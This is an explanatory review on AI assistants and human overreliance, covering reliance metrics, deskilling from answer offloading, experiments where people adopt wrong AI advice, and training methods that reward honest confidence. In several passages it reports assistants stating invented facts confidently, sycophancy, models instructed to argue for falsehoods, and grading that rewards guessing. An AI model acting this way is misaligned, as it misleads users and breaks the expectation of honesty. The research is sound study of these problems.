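# Designing AI assistants that build users' own ability instead of inviting deference

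## Relying on an assistant and learning from it

An AI assistant is a program such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini that answers requests in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a system that learns to produce text from a very large amount of existing text. People use these programs for homework, computer code, medical worries and office work, and the same request can get quite different kinds of help depending on how the company has set up the assistant. Research on that choice draws on the older fields of automation research, which studies when people should follow a machine's advice, and the psychology of learning, which studies what people retain after teaching ends.

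A student is stuck on 3/4 + 1/6 and asks for help. One assistant gives a full solution the student can copy, explaining that the lowest common denominator is 12, the fractions become 9/12 and 2/12, and the sum is 11/12. Another says that the two fractions need the same denominator first, and asks what number both 4 and 6 divide into. The student still has to find the 12, convert the fractions and add them. The second is a hint-first assistant, which gives hints and questions before solutions or instead of them.

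The full solution can harm a student who copies it, either because it is wrong or because copying it replaces the practice the exercise was meant to give. If the assistant had added the tops and the bottoms of the fractions and presented 4/10 in the same tidy steps, the student would have handed in a sum smaller than one of the fractions being added. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing Against Deskilling* that much of the research on reliance deals with advice that may be wrong, whereas in learning even correct help can reduce the thinking people do. A more accurate assistant gives fewer wrong answers but doesn't restore the lost practice. It may even increase the loss, since students have less reason to work anything out when the answers are nearly always good.

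### Accepting answers that may be wrong

In this literature, reliance is a behavior. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, distinguish it from trust, which is an attitude. The two often diverge. For example, a programmer with a deadline may paste in code from an assistant she distrusts. High trust ratings are therefore poor evidence that people accept the right answers, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 papers.

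Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu define appropriate reliance in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* as accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones. Overreliance means accepting an incorrect output, and underreliance means rejecting a correct one.

Suppose an assistant answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Ana accepts all 100 answers. She relies appropriately on the 80 right answers and overrelies on the 20 wrong ones, and she never underrelies because she rejects nothing. Ben answers each question himself before he looks at the assistant's answer. He and the assistant are both right on 50 questions and both wrong on 10. They disagree on the other 40, where the assistant is right 30 times and Ben 10 times, so Ben would score 60 alone. When they disagree, he switches to the assistant's answer 30 times, correctly in 25 cases, and keeps his own 10 times, correctly in 5.

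| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 80 | 75 |
| Right answers rejected (underreliance) | 0 | 5 |
| Wrong answers accepted (overreliance) | 20 | 15 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 0 | 5 |
| Final score | 80 | 80 |

Ana and Ben reach the same score by different routes, and Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, offer a way to tell them apart. They look only at disagreements and define a person's reliance level as

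Pr(final answer = assistant's answer | assistant's answer ≠ own answer).

If Ana would have given the same first answers as Ben, her reliance level is 100% and his is 30 out of 40, or 75%. An ideal judge, who can tell from what is on the screen who is right in each disagreement, would also follow the assistant 30 times out of 40, and would score 90. Ben follows it as often as he should, but on some of the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues call the ten points he loses discrimination loss. Ana's ten lost points are reliance loss, because nobody who follows the assistant every time can score above 80. The distinction matters for design. When people misjudge how often the assistant is right, Guo and colleagues suggest telling them its accuracy. When people know its accuracy but have not thought about the case in front of them, one possible remedy is a cognitive forcing function, an interface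 step that makes users think before they see or accept advice.

Even the ideal judge accepts the ten wrong answers where the judge's own answer was also wrong, and the plain count includes all ten as overreliance. Ten of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed avoid this problem by using a measure from Schemmer and colleagues. It leaves out every case where the advice matches the person's first answer, because those cases don't show whether the advice had any effect. It measures how often people who started out wrong switch to right advice (Ben did so 25 times out of 30) and how often people who started out right keep their answer despite wrong advice (Ben did so 5 times out of 10).

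Ana's policy may still be the best one open to her. If she can't tell wrong answers from right ones, accepting everything gets her 80 right answers, while trusting herself gets her 60. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, would call her reliance inappropriate on 20 questions if graded by outcome, but appropriate on all of them if graded by strategy, meaning by who was more likely to be right given what she could know. They prefer to grade by strategy. In their example, an AI makes the same forecast for two loan applications with identical details, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Graded by outcome, following the AI is appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, though no one could have told the two apart. They also accept the drawback that someone who defers based only on the assistant's track record can match the assistant but never beat it.

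Overreliance can mean either accepting an output that is wrong or accepting outputs more often than their accuracy warrants. Ana accepts a wrong output 20 times. Whether she also overrelies in the second sense depends on whether she had some way to spot the errors, so an interface that makes checking easy also changes how much reliance is sensible. Counting errors this way works only if each answer is clearly right or wrong. Passi and colleagues note that generative AI often produces text that is partly right, and for advice about a career or a relationship there may be no correct answer to check against.

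Accepting an answer also differs from deferring to it. Deference is adopting an assistant's answer in place of one's own judgement. When Ben rethinks a question and comes round to the assistant's view, he has used his own judgement. Deference can be reasonable, as it usually is with a good doctor. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) adopts a definition from the philosophical literature, in which an epistemic authority is roughly someone whom a person correctly believes able and willing to help with her questions in a subject, because that someone really is much more advanced in it. Performative authority is a confident, expert-sounding style without the evidence or accuracy to match. Ibrahim and colleagues call much the same thing "expert mimicry" and list citations, assertive phrasing and a confident tone among its ingredients. They give sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear at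 the expense of accuracy or the users' interests, as another reason why people stop checking. For a confident tone to be honest, it must be calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matches how often the answers are right.

### Losing practice to answers that are right

*Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines its subject as physical action that reduces the mental demands of a task, with everyday examples such as tilting the head to look at a rotated picture or setting a phone reminder. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes experiments in which offloading helped people immediately but hurt them on a surprise memory test. The harm nearly disappeared when they knew the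 test was coming.

How much a person learns therefore depends largely on what they hand over. A student who uses a calculator to multiply while learning to set up equations still practises the skill the lesson teaches. Maier and colleagues call the harmful case "answer offloading", which means asking the assistant for the complete solution to a task one is meant to practise. They connect it to an older distinction in classroom research between asking for enough help to continue on one's own and asking someone else to finish the task.

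To see whether people have missed out on practice by using an assistant, researchers have to measure both assisted performance, which is how well a person does a task with the assistant, and unaided performance, which is how well the same person later does the same kind of task without it. Perkins (1993) recounts that Salomon, Perkins and Globerson drew a similar distinction in 1991 between effects *with* a technology, which last while a person is using it, and effects *of* it, which remain afterwards.

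Students can do better on practice problems with an assistant's help and still learn less, as in this invented example. Two groups take a fractions test without help, and both average 40 out of 100. One group then practises for an hour with an assistant that gives full solutions, and gets 90% of the practice problems right. The other practises alone for an hour and gets 55% right. A week later, both groups take a new test without help. The group that used the assistant averages 50, and the group that practised alone averages 60.

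Students who used the assistant improved from 40 to 50, so a company that tested only its own users, before and after, could truthfully report a gain of ten points. But students who practised alone improved from 40 to 60, so the assistant's effect relative to ordinary practice is (50 − 40) − (60 − 40) = −10. Detecting this loss requires a comparison group and random assignment, since keener students might otherwise choose one group over the other. A fair test also holds study time equal, because the assistant would look good against students who spent the hour doing nothing and stayed at 40, and might look good even against students who practised alone for half as long.

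Trials have found that using AI can either harm or help learning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports a trial in which school students with unrestricted AI did worse on a later unaided exam than students without it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found higher unaided scores with AI for the same study time.

Psychologists knew long before chatbots that learning and performance can change independently. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines learning as the relatively permanent change that supports remembering after a delay and using a skill in new settings, and performance as the temporary ups and downs observed during or just after practice. In a 1930 experiment, Tolman and Honzik let rats wander a maze for ten days without a reward, and the rats made as many errors as others that were never rewarded. When food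 appeared on the eleventh day, their errors dropped at once to about the level of rats that had found food there from the start. They had been learning the maze all along, though their performance had not improved. An everyday example of the reverse is a student who crams, gets a good mark the next morning and remembers little a month later.

Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, argue that research on AI in education has often confused performance gains with learning. Their example is a meta-analysis of 69 studies, which was meant to examine student learning but reported a gain of 0.7 standard deviations in "academic performance". They think this gain mostly reflects success on the task at hand. They call for delayed tests and tests on new kinds of problem.

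Students can benefit from struggling through 3/4 + 1/6 even when the answer is a click away. The usual explanation is what Bjork and Bjork (2011), in *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way*, call desirable difficulties, conditions that slow people down during practice but make what they learn last longer. Examples include spreading study over several days and mixing different types of problem. In an experiment they describe, students learned formulas for the volumes of solids either one type at a time or all mixed together. A week later, the mixed group solved 63% of new problems and the other group solved 20%. Producing an answer oneself, rather than reading it, has a similar benefit, which is the reason to give the hint about 4 and 6. Bjork and Bjork's explanation is that retrieving something from memory strengthens it, while seeing it again when it is still fresh adds little.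 Learners tend to misjudge which practice works because easy practice feels like progress. But a difficulty helps only people who know enough to overcome it, so a student who has no idea what a denominator is will get nothing from a question about common denominators.

### Who does the thinking

A hint-first assistant leaves that effort to the student, but it cannot ensure that the student makes it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) builds a framework that separates the help an assistant offers from the thinking the user does. Z is the kind of help the interface is designed to give, ranging from complete answers through hints to feedback on the user's own attempt. A is the share of the thinking that the user actually does. It is a profile with several parts, since a person may plan a piece of work and leave the assistant to produce it, or let the assistant plan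 and then check every line. Y is the immediate product, such as the solved problem. K₀ and K₁ are the user's unaided ability before and after a period of use, and the gain is ΔK = K₁ − K₀.

The student with the fraction shows that Z, the available help, doesn't determine A, how she uses it. With the hint-first assistant, she can answer "don't know" to each question until the hints give her the full solution. Maier and colleagues note that users of older tutoring programs who clicked through hints to reach the answer tended to learn less. With the other assistant, she can cover the solution, do the sum herself, and then check her answer. Designers choose Z, but learning probably depends more on A. Designers can also try to influence A without changing Z, for instance with metacognitive feedback, which shows users how they have been using the assistant and what that means for their learning.

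This matters more for some people than for others. Fan distinguishes people who are using an ability they already have from people who are still forming one. An accountant who has added fractions for thirty years loses little by having a machine do it. The same person can be in both positions, such as an experienced programmer who is a beginner in an unfamiliar code library.

The framework also shows the limits of the evidence. Logs from a popular assistant cover millions of conversations and record Y, with some rough signs of A, but nobody tests those users afterwards, so ΔK is missing. Experiments do measure ΔK, but they randomise the interface or access to it, and the interface-design trials that Fan reviews had about a thousand participants at most. If participants who asked for explanations learned more than those who asked for answers, they may simply have been stronger or more motivated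 students. Fan found three experiments that randomised Z and none that randomised A, and so treats the idea that learning follows from the thinking people do themselves as a strong but unproven hypothesis.

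## Why people defer to fluent, confident answers

Suppose someone who saw the football film *Bend It Like Beckham* years ago has to say what color the team's uniform is. On her own, she tries to picture a match, gets a faint impression of red and white, and decides whether it is good enough to answer with. She may well say "I don't know". If she instead asks an assistant, and it wrongly replies that the team, the Hounslow Harriers, plays in yellow shirts with black trim and black shorts, she will probably answer "yellow".

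The reply comes at once, perhaps before she has finished searching her memory, and it is a single answer. A web search might have turned up two pages that disagree, which would have given her a reason to pause. The reply is also easy to read, and people tend to judge statements that read easily as more likely to be true. It sounds expert because it gives the club's correct name and a trim color nobody asked for. Nothing in it shows that it is a guess, which makes it an ordinary example of performative authority. A friend who half remembered the film would hesitate or say "yellow, I think", but an assistant often uses the same tone for facts and inventions.

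*Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* (2026), a review article, gives the example of an operations manager who writes emails in Hebrew and uses a language model to translate them into Thai before sending them. He has no reliable way to tell whether the tone or even the meaning survived, yet the process is so smooth that checking feels almost unnecessary. The review calls the result "artificial confidence", meaning certainty that comes from how the exchange goes rather than from the evidence. It proposes this as a concept and reports no new data.

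According to a simple rule from memory research, people give an answer when their confidence in it reaches some threshold, and otherwise they hold back. They raise the threshold when mistakes have worse consequences. The assistant's reply could raise the woman's confidence, because she now believes the shirts were yellow. It could also lower her threshold, because having something to write down makes answering feel acceptable. In both cases she says "I don't know" less often.

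### When people stop saying "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this decision, with 3,132 participants. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, including a uniform, a character's hairstyle and the color of a cartoon turtle, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions because language models trained on such text tend to invent them. Their model, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all the questions wrong.

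In Study 1a, participants in the AI group could send each question to the live model. It failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so in later studies the researchers showed one of three saved replies to each question. Almost all of the 18 saved replies were wrong, but one gave an answer the researchers accept as correct (the turtle is green) and another came close (a white uniform with blue trim, where the real one is white and red).

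In Study 1b, people without the AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 3%. Studies 2 to 4 added a penalty for some participants, who earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In Study 4, the AI's reply appeared next to every question whether or not people wanted it.

| Study | Penalty for errors | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
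|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | no | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | no | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | no | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | no | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (advice shown unasked) | no | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 (advice shown unasked) | yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with the AI answered more questions and got fewer of them right. Because access to it was assigned at random, some of them must have missed questions they would have got right without it.

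Participants were also much more confident with the AI. In Study 2, they rated their confidence after each question on a scale from 0 to 100. Without the AI and without a penalty, their average confidence was 30, close to the 28% of questions they got right. With the AI, it was 76, and they got 10% right. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that fluent advice lowers the confidence people need before they answer. The ratings are equally consistent with that threshold staying the same and people's confidence rising above it.

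The penalty helped a little, cutting the number of questions on which people asked for advice from 5.4 to 4.9 out of six in Study 2, and from 5.3 to 4.5 in Study 3. People with the AI also got more answers right when errors cost money, though they still did far worse than people without the AI. The researchers had predicted that the AI would weaken the penalty's effect on declining, but it didn't in any of the three studies. People declined slightly more often when errors cost money, with or without the AI.

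The payment rule makes it possible to work out what access to the AI cost. Let c be the share of questions a person gets right and s the share she declines, so that 1 − c − s is the share she gets wrong. Her expected earnings per question, in cents, are

10c − 10(1 − c − s) = 10(2c + s − 1).

This calculation works only if c is the share of all six questions that a participant answered correctly. Marcoccia and colleagues define correctness as each participant's proportion of correct answers, and they appear to count all six questions, since their Study 2 analysis includes people who declined every question. On that basis, people lost about 1.2 cents per question without the AI and 6.4 cents with it in Study 2, 0.6 and 6.0 cents in Study 3, and 0.7 and 6.4 cents in Study 4. If correctness instead meant the share of answered questions that were correct, the Study 2 losses would be 2.6 and 6.4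 cents, so people would still have lost more with the AI.

Anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing. Under this rule, answering helps only when a person is right more than half the time, but people in Study 2 without the AI were right on about 42% of the questions they chose to answer. They already guessed too often on their own, and with the AI, this led to much larger losses.

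Study 4 matters most for products such as search engines, which now put AI summaries above their results. People in that study almost stopped answering "I don't know" when they were shown advice, without having to ask for it or show any interest in it. Showing advice only when people asked for it, as Study 3 did, gave them little protection.

### Wrong advice on puzzles people could solve

People either remember film details or they don't, but they can work out the puzzles used in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026). They often get these puzzles wrong by going with their first thought. In a puzzle of this type, a notebook and a pen cost $5.50 together, and the notebook costs $5 more than the pen. The pen costs 25 cents. The tempting answer is 50 cents, but that would bring the total to $6.

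In the first experiment, 359 people tried seven such puzzles. 121 worked alone, and 238 could consult GPT-4o in a chat window if they wanted. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short rationale.

People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chat window solved 71.0% when the assistant was told to be right and 31.5% when it was told to be wrong. They opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles, and then followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. People with the chat window had an average confidence of 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone, and their confidence was not significantly lower if they had more puzzles with wrong advice. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) reports a similar pattern.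 Participants answered 67% of questions correctly when the assistant was right and 25% when it was wrong. They were slightly more confident when it was wrong, possibly because the wrong answers matched their intuitions.

Shaw and Nave call this behavior "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. The phrase spread quickly, along with a simplified version of the result. Constantin (2026), in *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*, reported that participants accepted incorrect answers 80% of the time, but that figure covers only the puzzles on which they opened the chat. Across all the puzzles where the chat was set to give a wrong answer, participants opened it and followed the wrong answer about 42% of the time (0.528 × 0.798).

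Some of those people would have made the same mistake unaided, since the wrong advice was the answer that the puzzles tempt people to give. The drop in accuracy is a better measure of harm, and it was 14.3 points across all the puzzles with wrong advice. If the advice made a difference only where people opened the chat, the drop on those puzzles was about 27 points (14.3 ÷ 0.528), which is serious but much smaller than one might assume from the "80%" figure.

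Following wrong advice also doesn't prove that someone failed to think. Shaw and Nave infer whether people thought from the answers they gave, so a person who reads the rationale, considers it and finds it convincing counts as having surrendered, just like a person who copies the number. Their interpretation has some indirect support, because people in this experiment who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed wrong advice less often, and people who trusted AI more followed it more often.

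Their third experiment tested whether incentives and feedback would help people judge advice. Of 450 participants, 238 earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and were told immediately after each puzzle whether they were right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others, and followed right advice slightly more often (92% against 88%). So they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just warier of all advice.

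The improvement is less impressive next to what the same people could do alone. Each participant also attempted one puzzle without the chat. Incentives with feedback made people try harder at everything, raising accuracy from 42% to 64% on the puzzle without the chat and from 31% to 46% on puzzles with wrong advice. With incentives and feedback, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 19 points compared with working alone, versus 12 points without them.

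Shaw and Nave gave the money and the feedback together, so their experiment can't show which one mattered. The small effects of money in the film experiments suggest that it was mostly the feedback. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides strong evidence for this. Participants answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant instructed to argue for a particular answer. In one experiment, the assistant argued for the right answer to each of the first four questions with some participants, and for the wrong answer to each with others. The fifth question was one the participant had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the assistant always argued against the correct answer.

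Among people who learned the correct answer after each conversation, 67% of those whose assistant had been right on the first four questions gave up their own correct answer on the fifth, compared with 21% of those whose assistant had been wrong on all four. Without this feedback, four wrong answers in a row made people no more careful. The figures were 38% and 48%, which do not differ significantly.

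The design did remove a clue that people normally have, which is how often an assistant contradicts them. Each participant had been confidently right about two of the first four questions and confidently wrong about the other two, so the always-right and always-wrong assistants each agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice. In everyday use, a consistently wrong assistant would repeatedly contradict someone who knows the subject fairly well. But people mostly ask about things they don't know, and the outcome of advice on a diet or a job application may come late or never become clear.

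### Separating manner from content

These results don't yet show that fluency itself persuades people, because nobody in the film experiments saw the same wrong answers in a halting or tentative form. Marcoccia and colleagues give three possible explanations that they can't tell apart: people may trust AI, seeing an answer on the screen may make it feel easier to commit, or fluent text may suppress the doubt that would otherwise make people pause.

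Jones and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of fluency, because some of their participants saw no conversation, only a line naming an answer as correct. On the fifth question, 17% of these people switched to the assistant's wrong answer, compared with 42% of those who discussed it. Persuasive style may not explain the whole difference, because the conversations also contained calculations, appeals to scientific laws and false facts. The assistant also had instructions to persuade and permission to say false things, which an ordinary assistant does not have.

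Arguments also sometimes helped people. On the earlier questions in that experiment, where people had firm views, the assistant won over those who disagreed with it (among people without feedback) 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 48% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. One-line answers showed no such difference, at 25% for true answers and 32% for false ones. A full argument apparently gives people who know something about a question something to evaluate. When people were unsure of their own answer, as on the last question in the first two experiments, the assistant persuaded them of false answers about as often as true ones.

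Another experiment by Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants arguing through the same kind of text chat. People ended up agreeing with GPT-5 in 83% of conversations and with the human advisers in 65%. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the humans', and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for them. Sounding expert may explain some of GPT-5's advantage, but some surely came from knowing more, because human advisers who had to defend a true answer often supported it with invented facts.

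An experiment must keep the information fixed to isolate the effect of how it is delivered. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) did this to test the effects of a voice and the word "I", when spoken replies from language models were still fairly new. Its 2,165 participants all saw the same answers to 20 questions on health, careers, medications, travel and cooking. Some only read the answers, while others also heard a computer-generated voice speak them. The answers began with "Here's what I found" for some participants and "Here's what the system found" for others.

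People who heard the voice rated the information as more accurate. The pronoun "I" had no general effect on accuracy ratings. It raised them for answers about medications and lowered them for answers about careers, perhaps because "I" sounds like an expert when the topic is medications and like someone with an opinion when the topic is careers. Neither the voice nor the pronoun changed how trustworthy people found the system overall or had a general effect on whether they said they would check the answers elsewhere. The experiment shows that a voice can make identical information seem more accurate, but it doesn't show that a voice makes people defer, because it measured ratings and not what people did with the advice.

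The evidence for fluency is weaker. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people evaluating chatbot answers were worse at recognizing errors when the answers were more fluent and plausible. However, the errors differed between chatbots and types of prompt, so the fluent answers may simply have contained subtler mistakes. *Eclipsing Expertise* (Essaied, Mellouli and Khoury, 2026) describes an experiment that would settle this, in which experts would see the same analysis, with the same logical error, in more and less polished language. The abstract describes the experiment's expected contribution but gives no results. Researchers have also varied the length of answers and how they express uncertainty, which are easier to change on their own than eloquence.

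### When deferring is sensible

Most people who follow an assistant's answer are being reasonable, because it has usually been right when they used it before and they have no particular reason to doubt it this time. Experiments that give people bad advice and count how many accept it may be treating a good habit as a mistake.

The objection is a strong one against the film experiments, because nobody told the participants that the researchers had picked questions the model would get wrong. Someone who expected the AI to be right 80% of the time would expect to earn 10 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 6 cents per question by following it and nothing by declining, so she would be wrong to say "I don't know". Her belief would also be reasonable. When Marcoccia and colleagues put the six questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but often got the others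 right.

The advice was usually wrong, so Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool can't explain why people stopped declining. But participants could act only on how reliable the tool seemed, so this argument goes too far. If we judge reliance by what a person could know at the time, as Fok and Weld prefer, much of this deference may have been appropriate.

Shaw and Nave accept that deferring can be the best choice. In their first experiment, for which they had to instruct GPT-4o to make mistakes, people with the chat window solved 71.0% of the puzzles when the assistant was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. People working alone solved 45.8%. At those rates, having the assistant would help whenever it was right on more than about 36% of the puzzles. With an assistant that was right 90% of the time, people would solve about 67%.

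The experiments can't show how often assistants mislead people in daily life, which depends on how often the assistants are wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues say nobody has yet tested whether advice that is usually correct reduces "I don't know" answers by as much. It might well do so, and when the advice is good, that change would usually benefit people.

The experiments do show that people are poor at noticing when a particular answer is wrong. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants followed right advice 93% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time, on puzzles where a little arithmetic would have exposed the error. Guo and colleagues would class much of this as discrimination loss, which a general warning to trust AI less would not fix. Someone who responded by ignoring the 90% assistant altogether would drop from 67% back to 46%.

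Helping people reject only the wrong answers is a better aim, though the average gain is small with a very reliable assistant. If people could ignore the tenth of that assistant's answers that are wrong and use their own ability instead, their score would rise from about 67% to 68.5%. The case for such help is strongest where assistants are wrong more often, or where a single mistake, such as a wrong dose of medicine, can do great harm.

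## Making stated confidence match accuracy

An assistant could help people reject its wrong answers by sounding unsure whenever it is likely to be wrong. This requires a signal inside the model that tracks which answers are likely to be wrong, and researchers have found one. A language model gives a probability to each word that might come next, so when it answers a multiple-choice question, researchers can read off the probability of each option's letter. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that the largest models of the time were well calibrated on such questions when the questions were suitably formatted. Options with a probability of about 70%, for example, were right about 70% of the time.

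The signal also predicts when a model will decline to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4o got 63.7% of four-option questions right when it had to choose an answer. The researchers then allowed it to decline, without telling it how confident it needed to be to answer. Its confidence in the first round was about ten times as strong a predictor of which questions it declined as the questions' difficulty or the other features they compared.

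Assistants often state guesses in the same tone as facts. This is partly because of how companies and researchers grade models, and partly because of the wording that human raters prefer.

### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

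Some errors of this kind are close to unavoidable at the start of training, when a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can get one right only if it has seen it, and seeing it once is often not enough. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. Companies then train the model further and could teach it to admit ignorance, but they judge the result with benchmarks, standard tests for comparing models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave partial credit, though possibly less than for a passable answer with invented facts.

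Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −k for a wrong answer. A model whose best answer has a probability p of being right can expect to score

p − k(1 − p)

if it answers, and 0 if it declines. Answering pays when p − k(1 − p) > 0, which rearranges to p > k/(1 + k). This is the abstention threshold.

| Penalty k | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above |
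|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing someone's birthday is worthwhile even with a one-in-365 chance of being right. The bonus rule in the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, under which people won or lost 10 cents, corresponds to k = 1.

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing the confidence threshold first and calculating the penalty from it. A grader who wants answers only above a confidence of t sets the penalty for a wrong answer at t/(1 − t) and states both numbers in the question. (For t = 75% their paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) They want this added to the benchmarks that companies already compete on, because another specialist test for made-up answers would change little while the main tests still favored guessing. They also think it matters that the threshold is stated in the question.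 A wrong guess does little harm in a pub quiz and a great deal in a pharmacy, so a model should be more willing to guess in the quiz. A model given the threshold can adapt to it, and researchers can check whether it does by comparing its accuracy and errors at different thresholds.

The argument explains why models guess, but it explains less well why they sound confident. A grader looking for the right date would normally give "I think it's 12 October" the same point as "It's 12 October", so this kind of grading doesn't reward a model for dropping the "I think". Kalai and colleagues also argue from incentives, and did not train models under different grading rules and compare the results.

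### Why hedges disappear

Preference training puts more direct pressure on wording, because it adjusts a model towards the responses that human raters or users prefer. Companies usually can't afford to have people rate every response, so they train a second program, called a reward model, to predict the ratings, and then adjust the assistant to produce responses with high predicted ratings.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou and colleagues, 2024) measured how such a reward model scored expressions of confidence. Plain statements averaged 4.03, those with a strengthening phrase such as "I'm certain" averaged 0.82, and those with a weakening phrase such as "I think" averaged −1.86. In datasets of human choices used for this kind of training, raters had not favored expressions of certainty, but they had tended to reject answers with hedges. Models that had gone through preference training used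 more strengthening phrases than weakening ones, while earlier versions did the opposite.

In the human data, raters may have rejected hedged answers because those answers were worse, not because they disliked hedging, since a model may hedge most when its answers are weakest. The effect on training could be much the same either way, because if hedged answers lose more often than plain ones, a reward model can learn to penalize hedging itself, even when the hedge is accurate.

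Training on right and wrong answers can also damage calibration, even without raters. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which well-calibrated models became overconfident after reinforcement learning, where a model tries many answers and shifts towards those that earn a reward. Developers use this method to train models that reason step by step before they answer, usually with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A lucky guess then earns as much as an answer the model knows, as in Kalai and colleagues' analysis.

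### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues had a model give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, then subtracted a penalty called the Brier score from its reward. The Brier score is the squared difference between q and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

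The last term doesn't depend on q. The term before it is never negative and is zero only when q = p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right.

The squaring is essential. If the penalty were the plain distance between q and the outcome, a model with a 70% chance of being right would get the lowest expected penalty by claiming to be certain.

| Stated confidence | Expected squared penalty | Expected plain-distance penalty |
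|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A model could still avoid the penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. The full reward prevents this by giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracting the penalty. If the model honestly states its chance p of being right, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². That is 0 for a deliberately wrong answer, 0.16 for an answer with a 40% chance of being right and 0.49 for one with a 70% chance, so the answer most likely to be right always has the highest expected reward. Some other penalties that encourage honest confidence can still make a deliberately wrong answer the better choice. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would get 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong one would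 get 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence to support a confident answer. To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence, calculated the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averaged the gaps.

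| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on new tasks | Calibration error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with squared penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The penalty barely reduced accuracy and nearly eliminated the calibration error on the kind of question the model had practised. With the usual reward, which scores only correctness, Damani and colleagues measured a calibration error of 0.37, exactly the error of a model that is right 63% of the time and claims to be 100% sure of every answer. The same calculation matches the result on the new tasks (1 − 0.539 = 0.46). Training for correctness alone apparently produced a model that reported near-total certainty whatever the question.

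A model that is right 62% of the time could state 62% confidence in every answer and have no calibration error, but this wouldn't help users tell which answers to doubt. Damani and colleagues therefore also measured how often a right answer was given higher confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as half. The result was 50%, no better than chance, with the usual reward and 69% with the squared penalty.

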